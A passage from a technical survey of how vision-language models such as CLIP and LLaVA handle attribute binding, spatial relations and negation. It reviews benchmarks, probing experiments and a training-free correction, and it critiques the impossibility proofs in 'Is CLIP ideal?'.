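Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible foils. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", a mechanical swap gives "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", while ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". The researchers then checked the foils against the images and removed any that also described the image correctly.

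The last step balanced the wording. For each item, they calculated how much better the correct caption scored than the foil on plausibility and on grammar:

$$g_1=M_1(T^p)-M_1(T^n),\qquad g_2=M_2(T^p)-M_2(T^n).$$

Here $T^p$ is the correct caption, $T^n$ is the foil, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two text-only models. The researchers sorted the items into a grid by $g_1$ and $g_2$, then discarded items until each cell held as many as its mirror image across zero. For every correct caption that sounds better than its foil, there is now a foil that sounds better than its correct caption by about the same amount. On the remaining 7,512 items, both text-only models score between 49% and 50%, where chance is 50%.

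On SugarCrepe, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 94.1% on replaced objects, but only 65.2% on replaced relations, 62.3% on swapped attributes and 60.2% on swapped objects. People score at least 97% on all four. A model can notice a replaced object just by recognizing which concepts are present, but it can't detect a swap that way. Only 912 of the items are swaps, so a model's average over the whole test is a poor measure of binding. The balancing also removes only the two clues that the researchers measured, and they acknowledge that others may remain. SugarCrepe leaves out negation because the negation word would reveal which caption is the foil, so researchers study negation with other tests, such as NegBench and VALSE.

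### When the answer follows a preference

A LLaVA-style model has to produce an answer, and that answer can be wrong even when the model correctly identifies everything in the picture. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph had the same colour or material. They then asked about each thing separately, for example "What is the color of the frisbee?", and compared the two replies. When the direct answer was wrong, this comparison gave the right answer 66.3% of the time.

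Models differed in which direct answer they favored. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched, so it mostly answered "different". InternVL3.5-8B leaned toward "same", with 51.8% right on the differing pairs and 76.2% on the matching ones. Changing "same" to "different" in the question reversed the correct answer, but the models gave contradictory answers to the two versions 31.4% of the time on average, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did so 91.6% of the time.

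Overall accuracy can hide this. Always answering "different" on the full set of 957 comparison questions would score 76.8%, more than the models' average of 72.4%.

Two experiments tested whether the models just needed a clearer view. In the first, on 600 questions, cropping and enlarging the two objects raised average accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.3%, while comparing the separate descriptions gave 83.8%. In the second, the researchers gave seven models their own descriptions and repeated the question. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.9% with the original image and to 88.1% without it. Replacing the image with a plain grey one gave 86.3%, so most of the gap between 79.9% and 88.1% came from what the original image contained.

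### Describing first, deciding later

Wu and Latecki turned this into a correction that needs no training. For the question "Is the motorcycle different in color than the sky?", it works as follows:

1. A program finds the two things and the property in the question: motorcycle, sky, colour.
2. A model describes each thing on its own. It receives the image but not the original question, and replies "white" and "blue".
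3. A fixed rule compares the descriptions. They differ, so the rule gives "yes". The model can also make this comparison itself, from the text alone.
4. The method averages this result with the model's direct answer.

For each possible answer $y$, the final probability is

$$p(y)=\tfrac12\,p_{\text{img}}(y)+\tfrac12\,p_{\text{desc}}(y),$$

where $p_{\text{img}}$ comes from the direct answer and $p_{\text{desc}}$ from the descriptions. If the direct answer gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the rule gives it 1, the average is 0.6 and the output becomes "yes". With a fixed rule, the descriptions therefore decide unless the model is completely certain. If a description is missing, the direct answer stands.

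For position questions, the description is a box around each object, and the rule compares the centres of the boxes. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction.

| Test | Source of descriptions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: comparisons in photographs | The model itself | 55.9 → 77.4 | 82.2 → 84.5 | 79.4 → 85.0 | 72.4 → 83.2 |
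| VAW-Pairs: attributes of two cropped objects | The model itself | 50.6 → 66.3 | 52.9 → 62.7 | 56.3 → 74.4 | 54.0 → 69.9 |
| ARO: attributes | The model itself | 68.3 → 77.1 | 95.6 → 96.2 | 96.0 → 96.4 | 91.3 → 93.5 |
| CLEVR: comparing two counts | The model itself | 53.1 → 59.6 | 82.8 → 99.3 | 61.0 → 76.9 | 78.7 → 91.2 |
| What'sUp: position | Qwen2.5-VL | 58.0 → 95.5 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 97.8 → 98.5 | 90.1 → 97.9 |
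| EmbSpatial: position and distance | Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8 → 75.0 | 69.6 → 78.1 | 75.8 → 82.5 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

When LLaVA-1.5 drew its own bounding boxes on 308 What'sUp questions, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 98.7%. It can therefore locate these objects one at a time, and most of its errors on these questions arise when it has to turn two locations into a relation such as "left of". A larger What'sUp experiment, in which LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 95.5%, doesn't show that the model can locate the objects, because Qwen2.5-VL drew the boxes and a rule compared them.

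Different models can give the same kind of wrong answer for different reasons. On the CLEVR questions, where guessing gives about 50%, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose only from 53.1% to 59.6% when its own separate counts were compared correctly, because those counts were too often wrong. Qwen2.5-VL reached 99.3% with the same method, so it usually counted well enough and went wrong in the comparison.

These experiments don't show what the models represent internally when they answer directly. Asking for a box may make a model compute a location that it doesn't compute when asked about "left" or "right". A model that states the wrong count may still represent the right number internally. For LLaVA-1.5, the comparison may be as much a language problem as a visual one. When it received its two descriptions as text, without the image, its answer agreed with them only 58.2% of the time.

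### What fine-tuning on hard negatives teaches

Researchers often try to fix such failures by training models on wrong answers that differ only slightly from the right one. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tests what models learn from this, using CompHall, a set of 2,860 questions about position, attributes, counts and parts. One question asks where a person is relative to a car, with the options "right of", "left of" and "above". Every question has three options, so chance accuracy is 33.3%.

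Part of CompHall has the same flaw as ARO. One foil is "The pants is wearing the man". On 500 extra questions of this type, six models scored 66–95% when a grey image replaced the photograph. Rewording the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall score from 38.3% to 48.5% without any training.

Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's score with the image from 48.5% to 51.1%, which was not a statistically significant change, and its score without the image from 39.2% to 44.6%. The model evidently learned mostly from the text of the questions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved more clearly, from 53.0% to 59.8%, while Idefics2-8B hardly changed.

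Chodavarapu also tested the models on spatial questions from a separate benchmark, CV-Bench, and trained versions of them on only some types of question. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Before training | All question types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
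| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement required spatial training questions, so practice with multiple choice alone doesn't explain it. In LLaVA-NeXT, about two thirds of the improvement carried over to direction words that had appeared only in wrong answers during training, which suggests that the model learned something about position beyond a few specific words.

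These figures are averages over both orders of the two options. With only the benchmark's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain would have been 6.7 points instead of 3.2, and Idefics2's would have been 0.8 instead of 6.0.

Reversing the options also shows what kind of bias a model has. Before any fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to 74% of true-or-false statements about spatial relations when "true" was option A, and to 98.5% when "true" was option B. This suggests an affirmation bias, a preference for "true" itself, perhaps with a weaker preference for the second option. A model that favoured option A would have answered "true" less often after the switch. LLaVA-NeXT had a position bias, picking option A 79% of the time in one order and 85% in the other.

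Fine-tuning can worsen a model's bias toward answering "true". Versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on other question types, with or without spatial questions, answered "true" to 92–100% of the statements in both orders, and their accuracy fell by about 3 points. Training on spatial questions alone left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy almost unchanged and raised even LLaVA-NeXT's by only 3.1 points. LLaVA-NeXT's much larger gain on CV-Bench therefore depended partly on the multiple-choice format.

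### Which tests still separate models?

ARO's attribute questions and What'sUp no longer separate recent small models well. In Wu and Latecki's comparison, every model except LLaVA-1.5 scored between 92% and 96% on ARO's attribute questions and between 91% and 98% on What'sUp. The ARO scores also call for caution because a language model can use the captions' plausibility to choose between them.

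Comparing counts separates the same seven models much better, with scores from 61% to 92%. They score 62–82% on the GQA comparisons and 65–79% on EmbSpatial. On VAW-Pairs, all seven score only 53–57%, where guessing gives 50%, so the test leaves room for improvement but doesn't yet rank them. On CompHall, three newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, score only 40–51% on spatial questions and 39–45% on counting. Researchers have since built more specific counting tests, including VLMCountBench and DecoyCount.

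Scores for the largest commercial models of 2026 on Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe are hard to find. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a previous best Winoground group score of 58.75%, which GPT-4V reached with specially tuned prompts. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the gap between its score and the human score of 85.5% is weak evidence about current systems.

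## Does CLIP know which attribute belongs to which object?

CLIP does little better than chance at choosing between a caption and the same caption with the colours swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this on three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour of a particular object, using either CLIP's image vectors alone or its text vectors alone. Both kinds of probe were almost always right.

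| Scenes | Right caption chosen (chance 50%) | Image probe | Text probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR: coloured or textured animals | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE: coloured animals | 50% | 95% | 100% |

Both vectors therefore seem to contain the pairings, while the similarity score between them ignores them.

### Reading colours from one vector

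Each probe handles one kind of object. The cube probe, for example, takes the vector of a scene that contains a cube and predicts which of eight colours the cube is. Random guessing would be right 12% of the time, but about 50% is a better baseline, because even a bag of concepts contains enough information to narrow the choice to the two colours in the scene.

In PUG:SPAR, the second set, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a probe could use position instead of binding. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore rendered a third set of 88,704 new pictures in which colour and position are independent. The image probes still scored 95%.

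As a control, new encoders were trained from scratch to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. The text score is surprisingly high for a network that never had to learn the pairings. CLIP's 100% is still better, but the control reduces the gap that needs explaining from 88 points to 15.

In another test, each picture was full of green spheres and red cubes, and a linear classifier had to detect whether it also contained one red sphere. The red sphere added no new colour or shape. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. CLIP itself performed at chance when choosing between two captions, as did a classifier trained on the vectors of an untrained CLIP.

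CLIP loses some of the pairings in crowded scenes. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty about which objects are present, in bits, and calculated the share that a vector removes. They tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, on pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Its summary vector removed 48.5% of the uncertainty when read by a deep network, but only 14.3% when read by a linear probe. The full set of patch vectors removed 92.2%.

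Huang and colleagues combined CLIP's summary vector with the average of its patch vectors. On a similar set of shapes, this removed 48–56% of the uncertainty about which colour belonged to which shape that remained once the colours and shapes present were known. If some of CLIP's pairings can also be read only by a nonlinear network, CLIP can't use them to match images with captions, because its similarity score is linear in the image vector.

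### A scene as a sum of its objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, investigated the form in which the vectors hold the pairings. They call a single property such as "red" or "cube" a concept, and a combination such as "red cube" an object. A model has concept recognition if, for every scene, the concepts present score higher than the absent ones. Object recognition is the same requirement for whole objects:

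$$\min_{o\ \text{present}} u\cdot v_o \;>\; \max_{o'\ \text{absent}} u\cdot v_{o'},$$

where $u$ is the image vector and $v_o$ the text vector for object $o$. For a red cube and a blue sphere, "red cube" and "blue sphere" must both score higher than "blue cube" and "red sphere". Binding requires both kinds of recognition.

A pure bag of concepts cannot meet the second requirement. Suppose a scene's vector is the sum of one vector per concept, with these invented values:

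$$c_{\text{red}}=(2,0),\quad c_{\text{blue}}=(0,2),\quad c_{\text{cube}}=(1,1),\quad c_{\text{sphere}}=(3,0).$$

| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (2,0) + (1,1) = (3,1) | (0,2) + (3,0) = (3,2) | (6,3) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (0,2) + (1,1) = (1,3) | (2,0) + (3,0) = (5,0) | (6,3) |

The two sums are identical because they add the same four vectors in a different order, so no probe or caption can distinguish the scenes. Now suppose the vector for a red cube is "red" plus "cube" plus an extra $(0,1)$ specific to that pair. The first scene then becomes $(6,4)$ and the second stays at $(6,3)$. In a model that adds up object vectors, only such extra parts distinguish a scene from its swapped version.

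Uselis and colleagues estimated each object's vector by averaging the CLIP vectors of all scenes that contain the object, separately for first and second position. They did the same for concepts. Then they used $R^2$ to measure how well the sums reproduce the real scene vectors. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the sums do no better than the average scene vector.

| Encoder | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
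|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Untrained, text | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CLIP, PUG:SPARE images | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, PUG:SPARE images | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Most of what varies between CLIP's scene vectors is therefore a bag of concepts, and the objects add about 10 points. That margin is only a rough measure of binding, because it grows to 45 points for images when a single vector is used for both positions (0.75 for objects and 0.30 for concepts). Vectors that differ by position can also encode some of the pairing, since "red, first object" and "cube, first object" describe the same object.

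### Replacing and removing objects

If scenes are sums of objects, it should be possible to change one object by arithmetic:

$$u' = u - o_{\text{red cube}} + o_{\text{green cube}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues found the real scene whose vector was closest to $u'$. On CLEVR, it was the intended scene almost every time, and 97% of the time when they estimated the object vectors from pictures of single objects. The method also worked fairly well on 625 generated pictures of patterned mugs, chairs and similar objects, which look more natural than CLEVR scenes. There, the closest vector was the intended one in 68% of edits, compared with 0.16% by chance.

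These results are for scenes whose two objects share no attributes. If both are red, or both are cubes, the success rate on CLEVR falls from 100% to 38%, and with the larger ViT-L/14 it falls from 98% to 10%. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects' vectors overlap, so removing one damages the other. CLIP's image vectors are thus only roughly sums of separate object vectors, and the approximation is worst when the objects share an attribute, which is also when binding errors are most likely.

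In a second experiment, they subtracted either the concept parts or the object parts from each scene vector and trained new probes on the remainder. The table gives the accuracy for images.

| Subtracted from the vector | CLIP: concepts | CLIP: objects | Untrained: concepts | Untrained: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Concept parts | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
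| Object parts | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Parts of the wrong objects | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

After subtracting the average for "red", a probe can no longer detect red, but a probe can still identify a red cube. The subtraction probably removes what all red objects share, which a linear probe for red needs, and leaves the part specific to red cubes, which is enough to identify them. This is good evidence that the vectors contain more than a bag of concepts.

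The collapse to 0.01 is less informative than it looks. Each object part is an average over the scenes with that object, so subtracting it removes almost exactly what a linear probe relies on in any encoder. The untrained encoder shows the same collapse. The control in the last row also has a flaw. Its choice of wrong object depends on which object is in the scene, so the subtraction itself adds information about that object. In the untrained text encoder, this raises object accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93.

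A probe can also recover many pairings from the untrained encoder, where it scores 0.71, so part of what probes find in CLIP may come from the architecture and from how simple the scenes are.

### Does one of the encoders lose the pairings?

An earlier explanation was that the text encoder is at fault. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) used about three million web captions to train a language model to reconstruct captions from CLIP's text vectors, then tested it on 18,100 new phrases. For ViT-L/14, it reproduced 81.8% of phrases like "an orange cat" exactly, but only 23.6% of phrases like "an orange cat and a brown dog". For phrases where attributes had to go with particular objects, 55.5% of the reconstructions that had all the right words had them in the wrong order.

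Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder for this purpose that also produced one vector per caption. On average, 92.9% of captions could be reconstructed exactly from its vectors, so the size of the vector was not the obstacle.

They also compared caption reconstruction with image-caption matching on 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word. When the decoder failed to recover at least one of the two captions, CLIP failed to match the captions to the right images 83% of the time. When the decoder recovered both, CLIP still failed 47% of the time. Information missing from the text vector can therefore explain some errors, but many remain even when the vector contains enough information to recover both captions.

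Differences in training may explain why one method finds the pairings in nearly every text vector while another gets half of them wrong. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds or thousands of captions of one form, with a handful of objects and colours. The decoder learned from ordinary web captions but was tested on random combinations of nouns, and its learned bias towards likely phrases may have interfered. The vector may therefore contain the pairings in a form that a decoder has to learn separately for each combination. *TIE* (2026) also found traces of the pairings early in CLIP's text encoder. Attention in the first layer indicates which attribute goes with which object, although the distances between attribute and object embeddings overlap heavily for right and wrong pairs.

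Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, blamed the image encoder instead. They recorded 24,576 neurons in CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 500 pictures of simple shapes and listed the 30 pictures that activated each neuron most. Many of the more selective neurons responded to several unrelated features. For example, one in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. They hypothesise that this mixing makes CLIP confuse which features belong together.

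To test this, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues calculated how much the 1,000 most selective neurons mixed each pair of features. Features that shared more neurons tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output and be easier to confuse, but the researchers call the correlation weak. They did not change any neurons to see whether binding improved. They also measured errors in which one feature is mistaken for another, such as red for pink, rather than errors in which red is attached to the wrong shape. Some mixing is necessary for binding in a single vector, since neurons for single colours and single shapes would only add up to a bag of concepts.

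### Aligning the two vectors with a matrix

The clearest test of these explanations is a small addition to CLIP that Koishigarina and colleagues call LABCLIP. They left both encoders frozen and inserted a matrix $A$ into the comparison, so that the score became

$$u\cdot (A v).$$

They trained only $A$, starting from the identity matrix and using swapped captions as negatives. A matrix cannot add information about a scene that the vectors lack, so if either encoder had discarded the attribute-object pairings, the score would have stayed at chance.

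On scenes left out of training, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. For simple two-object scenes, both vectors therefore contain the pairings, but in forms that don't match, so the main cause can't be a lossy text encoder or mixed neurons in the image encoder. The weights of the image and text probes also support this, since their cosine similarity was only 0.09–0.20 before the text vectors went through $A$ and 0.65–0.78 afterwards.

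The improvement was much smaller for photographs. A matrix trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, raised the score of the smaller ViT-B/32 from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute questions and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. A matrix trained only on ordinary COCO captions reached 69% on SugarCrepe, so more than half of the gain there did not depend on swapped captions. The version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained on swapped captions scores 71% and 75%, hardly better than the matrix. The matrix also lowered accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

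### Familiar pairs and new pairs

The probes and the matrix were tested on new scenes made up of objects that had appeared in training. A brown cube, for example, might appear with a blue sphere in training and with a red cylinder in the test. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) set a harder test by leaving some objects, say brown cubes, out of every training scene.

After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 0.25% on this test. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on the same data, and it scored 1.29%. In their example of this kind of test, the model chooses among five captions that each name one object, so guessing would score 20%. Scores near zero mean that the models consistently chose a wrong object, perhaps because they had learned to favour the ones seen in training. When Koishigarina and colleagues redistributed the scenes so that every object appeared in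 training, the matrix scored 94.3%.

Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation based on an encoder's binding function, which maps the list of objects in a scene to the vector the encoder produces. CLIP has one such function for images and one for text. If both functions followed a simple rule for combining an attribute with an object, such as "brown" with "cube", matching the functions on some combinations would also match them on the rest. But if each function represents every combination separately, matching them on some combinations doesn't help match them on others.

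To test whether CLIP's functions follow a simple rule, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from the concepts in a scene:

1. They divided the possible objects into a training set and a held-out set, with between 10% and 90% in training.
2. A network with one hidden layer received a code for each colour and shape in a scene, and learned to output the vector that CLIP produces for it.
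3. After training, the network predicted the vectors of scenes made up entirely of held-out objects.
4. Linear probes trained on real CLIP vectors then tried to read the concepts and objects from the predictions.

The probes recovered 97% of the concepts from the best networks' predicted image vectors, but the right objects in only 17% of scenes. Object recognition for images never exceeded 20%. For text vectors, the probes recovered 100% of the concepts and the right objects in 21% of scenes. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. If a predicted vector contained two colours and two shapes but no information about how they pair up, four objects would be equally plausible, and picking two at random would give the right ones one time in six, or 17%. The predicted image vectors therefore contained practically no usable information about new pairings.

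The networks may have failed partly because of how they were tested. CLEVR has only 24 possible objects and PUG:SPARE 96, so a network has few examples from which to infer a rule. The input codes also don't indicate that red is closer to orange than to blue, so a rule based on similarity between colours would be hard to find. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes are synthetic and that any measure of complexity depends on the networks used to approximate CLIP.

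The explanation fits the results for new pairs well. The matrix aligns the objects it was trained on and fails on the others, as one would expect if the two encoders had separate entries for each pair. The explanation is less convincing as an account of why CLIP fails in the first place, because CLIP's 400 million training captions probably include many phrases such as "red cube" and "blue sphere". The matrix shows that familiar pairs can be aligned without simplifying either binding function. DINOv2 gave a similar result, 10% for objects and 100% for concepts, although it was not trained to match a text encoder. Complex binding functions may therefore be common among image encoders, whether or not they cause the mismatch with text.

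For familiar pairs, the lack of any reward for alignment during training is a better explanation. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts an upper limit on that reward in a simplified version of CLIP's training, with one wrong caption per image. Take any model that binds correctly, and replace its score for each caption by the average over all captions with the same words. The resulting bag of concepts has a loss that is higher by at most

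$$(\pi+\pi')\ln 2,$$

plus a term that becomes very small when unrelated captions are easy to reject. Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and $\pi'$ is the chance that a random caption happens to contain the same words. If these add up to one in 10,000, perfect binding lowers the loss by only about 0.00007. Lo also shows that a model which always prefers the swapped caption would pay almost nothing for it.

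This also helps explain why the matrix reached 95% on CLEVR even when Koishigarina and colleagues added no swapped captions. With only 192 combinations of two objects, ordinary batches probably contained many swaps by chance, unlike the batches CLIP was trained on.

The two explanations are compatible. CLIP's training barely rewards aligning the pairings, and the way each encoder stores them prevents an alignment learned on some pairs from generalising to others. Nobody has yet tested the storage explanation directly by simplifying the binding functions of a pretrained CLIP and measuring whether its matching improves. Small dual encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did learn to bind new pairs, which counts against the view in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that recognising concepts and recognising objects conflict in a space like CLIP's.

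## Can a single vector represent binding, position and negation at all?

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues try to prove that CLIP's failures come from its design, so no training data could fix them. They argue that if unit vectors compared by cosine similarity represent what a picture contains, they cannot also represent binding, spatial relations or negation. But the proof relies on assumptions beyond its stated conditions, and other researchers have since trained dual encoders that achieve the binding it rules out.

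### The four conditions

Kang and colleagues let the encoders place images and texts anywhere on the unit sphere, and ask whether any placement meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Content | An image is more similar to the names of objects in it than to the names of absent objects. Images of the same object with different attributes or positions are more similar to each other than to images of another object. |
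| 2. Binding | Changing an object's attribute changes the image vector. A red cube is closer to "red" than a blue cube is. Scenes with swapped attributes get different vectors. |
| 3. Space | Changing an object's location or its relation to another object changes the image vector. Images that share a location or relation are more similar than images that don't. |
| 4. Negation | No text is less similar to "not a dog" than "dog" is. An image of a dog is less similar to "not a dog" than to any other text. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are more similar than "dog" and "cat", because many pictures fit both. |

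According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of these conditions at once, but the proofs cover only pairs that include the first condition.

### From a sum of objects to identical scenes

Lemma 1 concerns an image of two objects, $x^1$ and $x^2$, out of $M$ possible ones. Kang and colleagues define its ideal vector as the unit vector that maximises

$$\mathbf{i}(x^1,x^2)\cdot\Big[\mathbf{i}(x^1)+\mathbf{i}(x^2)-\sum_{j=3}^{M}\mathbf{i}(x^j)\Big],$$

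where $\mathbf{i}$ stands for an image vector. They treat the sum of all $M$ object vectors as zero, because random directions should cancel out. The bracket then equals $2(\mathbf{i}(x^1)+\mathbf{i}(x^2))$, so the ideal vector is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length one.

Lemma 2 adds attributes. A red car has to stay close to other cars, so its vector is mostly "car" plus a small change. Kang and colleagues assume that this change points along the text vector for "red", $\mathbf{t}(a)$:

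$$\mathbf{i}(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a).$$

The weight $p$ depends only on $\delta$ and on how similar the object is to the attribute. If "red" is equally similar to cars and balls, $p$ is the same for both. By Lemma 1, a red car and a black ball then give a vector proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)+q\,\mathbf{t}(b).$$

A black car and a red ball give the same four terms, so the two scenes have the same vector. This violates the second condition.

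### The conditions don't require the optimum

The conditions are inequalities, so many vectors can satisfy them. Lemma 1 picks the one that maximises a particular score. Suppose "cube" and "sphere" lie along the first two axes and no object has a component along the third. Lemma 1 gives $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ for a picture of both. But $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$ and $(0.6, 0.6, -0.53)$ also score 0.6 with "cube" and "sphere" and 0 with objects on other axes. Both identify the objects correctly, and the third number can be used to encode which colour goes with which shape.

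The step that sets the sum of all object vectors to zero is also doubtful. The sum of 500 nearly orthogonal unit vectors has a length of about 22. The sum is zero if the vectors form a regular simplex, with the same angle between every pair, but Kang and colleagues introduce that arrangement only later, for negation.

Lo proves a more general result. With vectors of $N$ numbers and scenes of up to $N/2$ objects (256 for a 512-dimensional CLIP), some placement ranks present objects above absent ones and every correct caption above all wrong ones, including swaps. The construction has three steps:

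1. Place the object names on the sphere so that a flat cut can separate any group of up to $N/2$ names from the rest.
2. For each scene, choose a direction that ranks the names of its objects above all others.
3. Give the picture and its caption that same direction. Their similarity is then 1, and every other caption scores less.

This placement works like a lookup table, so it doesn't show that a network could learn a rule for new scenes. Lo's version of the conditions also leaves out spatial relations, negation and the similarity between images of the same object.

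*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed number of embedding dimensions, there are collections in which some sets of documents can never be the top results for any query. But the proof doesn't show which kinds of query will fail, so it gives no reason to single out binding or negation.

### A product separates the swapped scenes

Lemma 2 can fail even if Lemma 1 holds, because an attribute's effect may depend on the object. Kang and colleagues considered this dependence only as random noise, and in their simulations the similarity between swapped scenes stayed at about 1. Strictly, any similarity below 1 meets their condition, and a systematic dependence can separate the scenes much further than the noise did.

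Let red and cube count as $+1$, and blue and sphere as $-1$. Each object gets an extra coordinate, the product of its colour's number and its shape's number:

| | "red" | "blue" | "cube" | "sphere" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Scene 1 (sum)** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Red sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
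| **Scene 2 (sum)** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **−2** |

The first four coordinates are a bag of concepts and are identical for the two scenes, but the product has opposite signs. Both sums have length $\sqrt{14}$, so the cosine similarity between the scenes is $(1+1+4+4-4)/14=0.43$. If the text encoder uses the same code, the right caption scores 1 and the swapped caption scores 0.43.

This code also meets the first condition. The words "cube" and "sphere" each have their own axis and score 0.53 with both scenes, while "cylinder" has another axis and scores 0. A red cube has a similarity of 0.50 with a blue cube and at most 0.17 with a sphere. A code can therefore meet the first two conditions together, at least for these few objects, even though each scene is still a sum of its objects.

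Using a product instead of storing a separate entry for each pair also lets a network compute the last coordinate for a blue sphere from its numbers for "blue" and "sphere", even if its training data contained no blue spheres.

A vector needs sums as well as products to support queries about both full captions and single words, as Lo shows with a code built on products. The code gives each object and each attribute a random string of $+1$s and $-1$s, multiplies each object's string by its attribute's string number by number, and adds up the results for the scene. With $k$ objects, the right caption scores about $2/k$ higher than the swapped one. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the margin was 0.9995 for two objects and 0.2493 for eight. But the word "cube" alone scores close to zero whether or not the scene contains a cube, because multiplying by the colour's string hides the shape.

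### Position

The spatial proof in the supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* uses three images of the same two objects, such as a mug and a plate. In the first and second images, both objects are in the left half of the frame. In the first and third, the mug is to the left of the plate. The first image should therefore be more similar to each of the others than to an image that shares neither feature.

Kang and colleagues again choose an optimum by pulling each image towards the captions that fit it and pushing it away from the ones that don't. The third image fits exactly the captions that the second doesn't, so the spatial parts of their vectors are opposites, $\mathbf{e}_3=-\mathbf{e}_2$. If the first image is similar to one of them, it must be dissimilar to the other.

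The conditions don't require opposites. With separate coordinates for "left half", "right half", "mug left of plate" and "mug right of plate", the spatial parts are

$$\mathbf{e}_1=(1,0,1,0),\qquad \mathbf{e}_2=(1,0,0,1),\qquad \mathbf{e}_3=(0,1,1,0).$$

The first has a dot product of 1 with each of the others and 0 with an image that shares neither feature, so the contradiction disappears. A second spatial argument has the same weakness. Kang and colleagues say that "beside", as a mixture of "left of" and "right of", would lose all spatial content because the two cancel out, but that happens only if their vectors point in opposite directions.

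### Negation

For "not x", the supplement looks for the text vector that is as far as possible from images of $x$ and as close as possible to images of everything else combined. If the object vectors sum to zero, the answer is

$$\mathbf{t}(\neg x)=-\mathbf{t}(x),$$

assuming that an object's image and text vectors coincide. The two minus signs then cancel, so $\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg y)=\mathbf{t}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)$. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" end up exactly as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although the fourth condition requires them to be more similar.

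Once more, this is only the most extreme choice. Suppose the text encoder reserves a direction $n$ for negation, at right angles to all the object vectors, and uses

$$\mathbf{t}(\neg x)=-0.6\,\mathbf{t}(x)+0.8\,n.$$

For five objects in a regular simplex, the similarities are:

| Pair of texts | With $-\mathbf{t}(x)$ | With a negation direction |
|---|---|---|
| "chair", "penguin" | −0.25 | −0.25 |
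| "chair", "not a chair" | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| "penguin", "not a chair" | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "not a chair", "not a penguin" | −0.25 | 0.55 |

With the extra direction, "chair" is still the text least similar to "not a chair", and the two negated texts are now more similar to each other than the two objects are, so all parts of the fourth condition hold.

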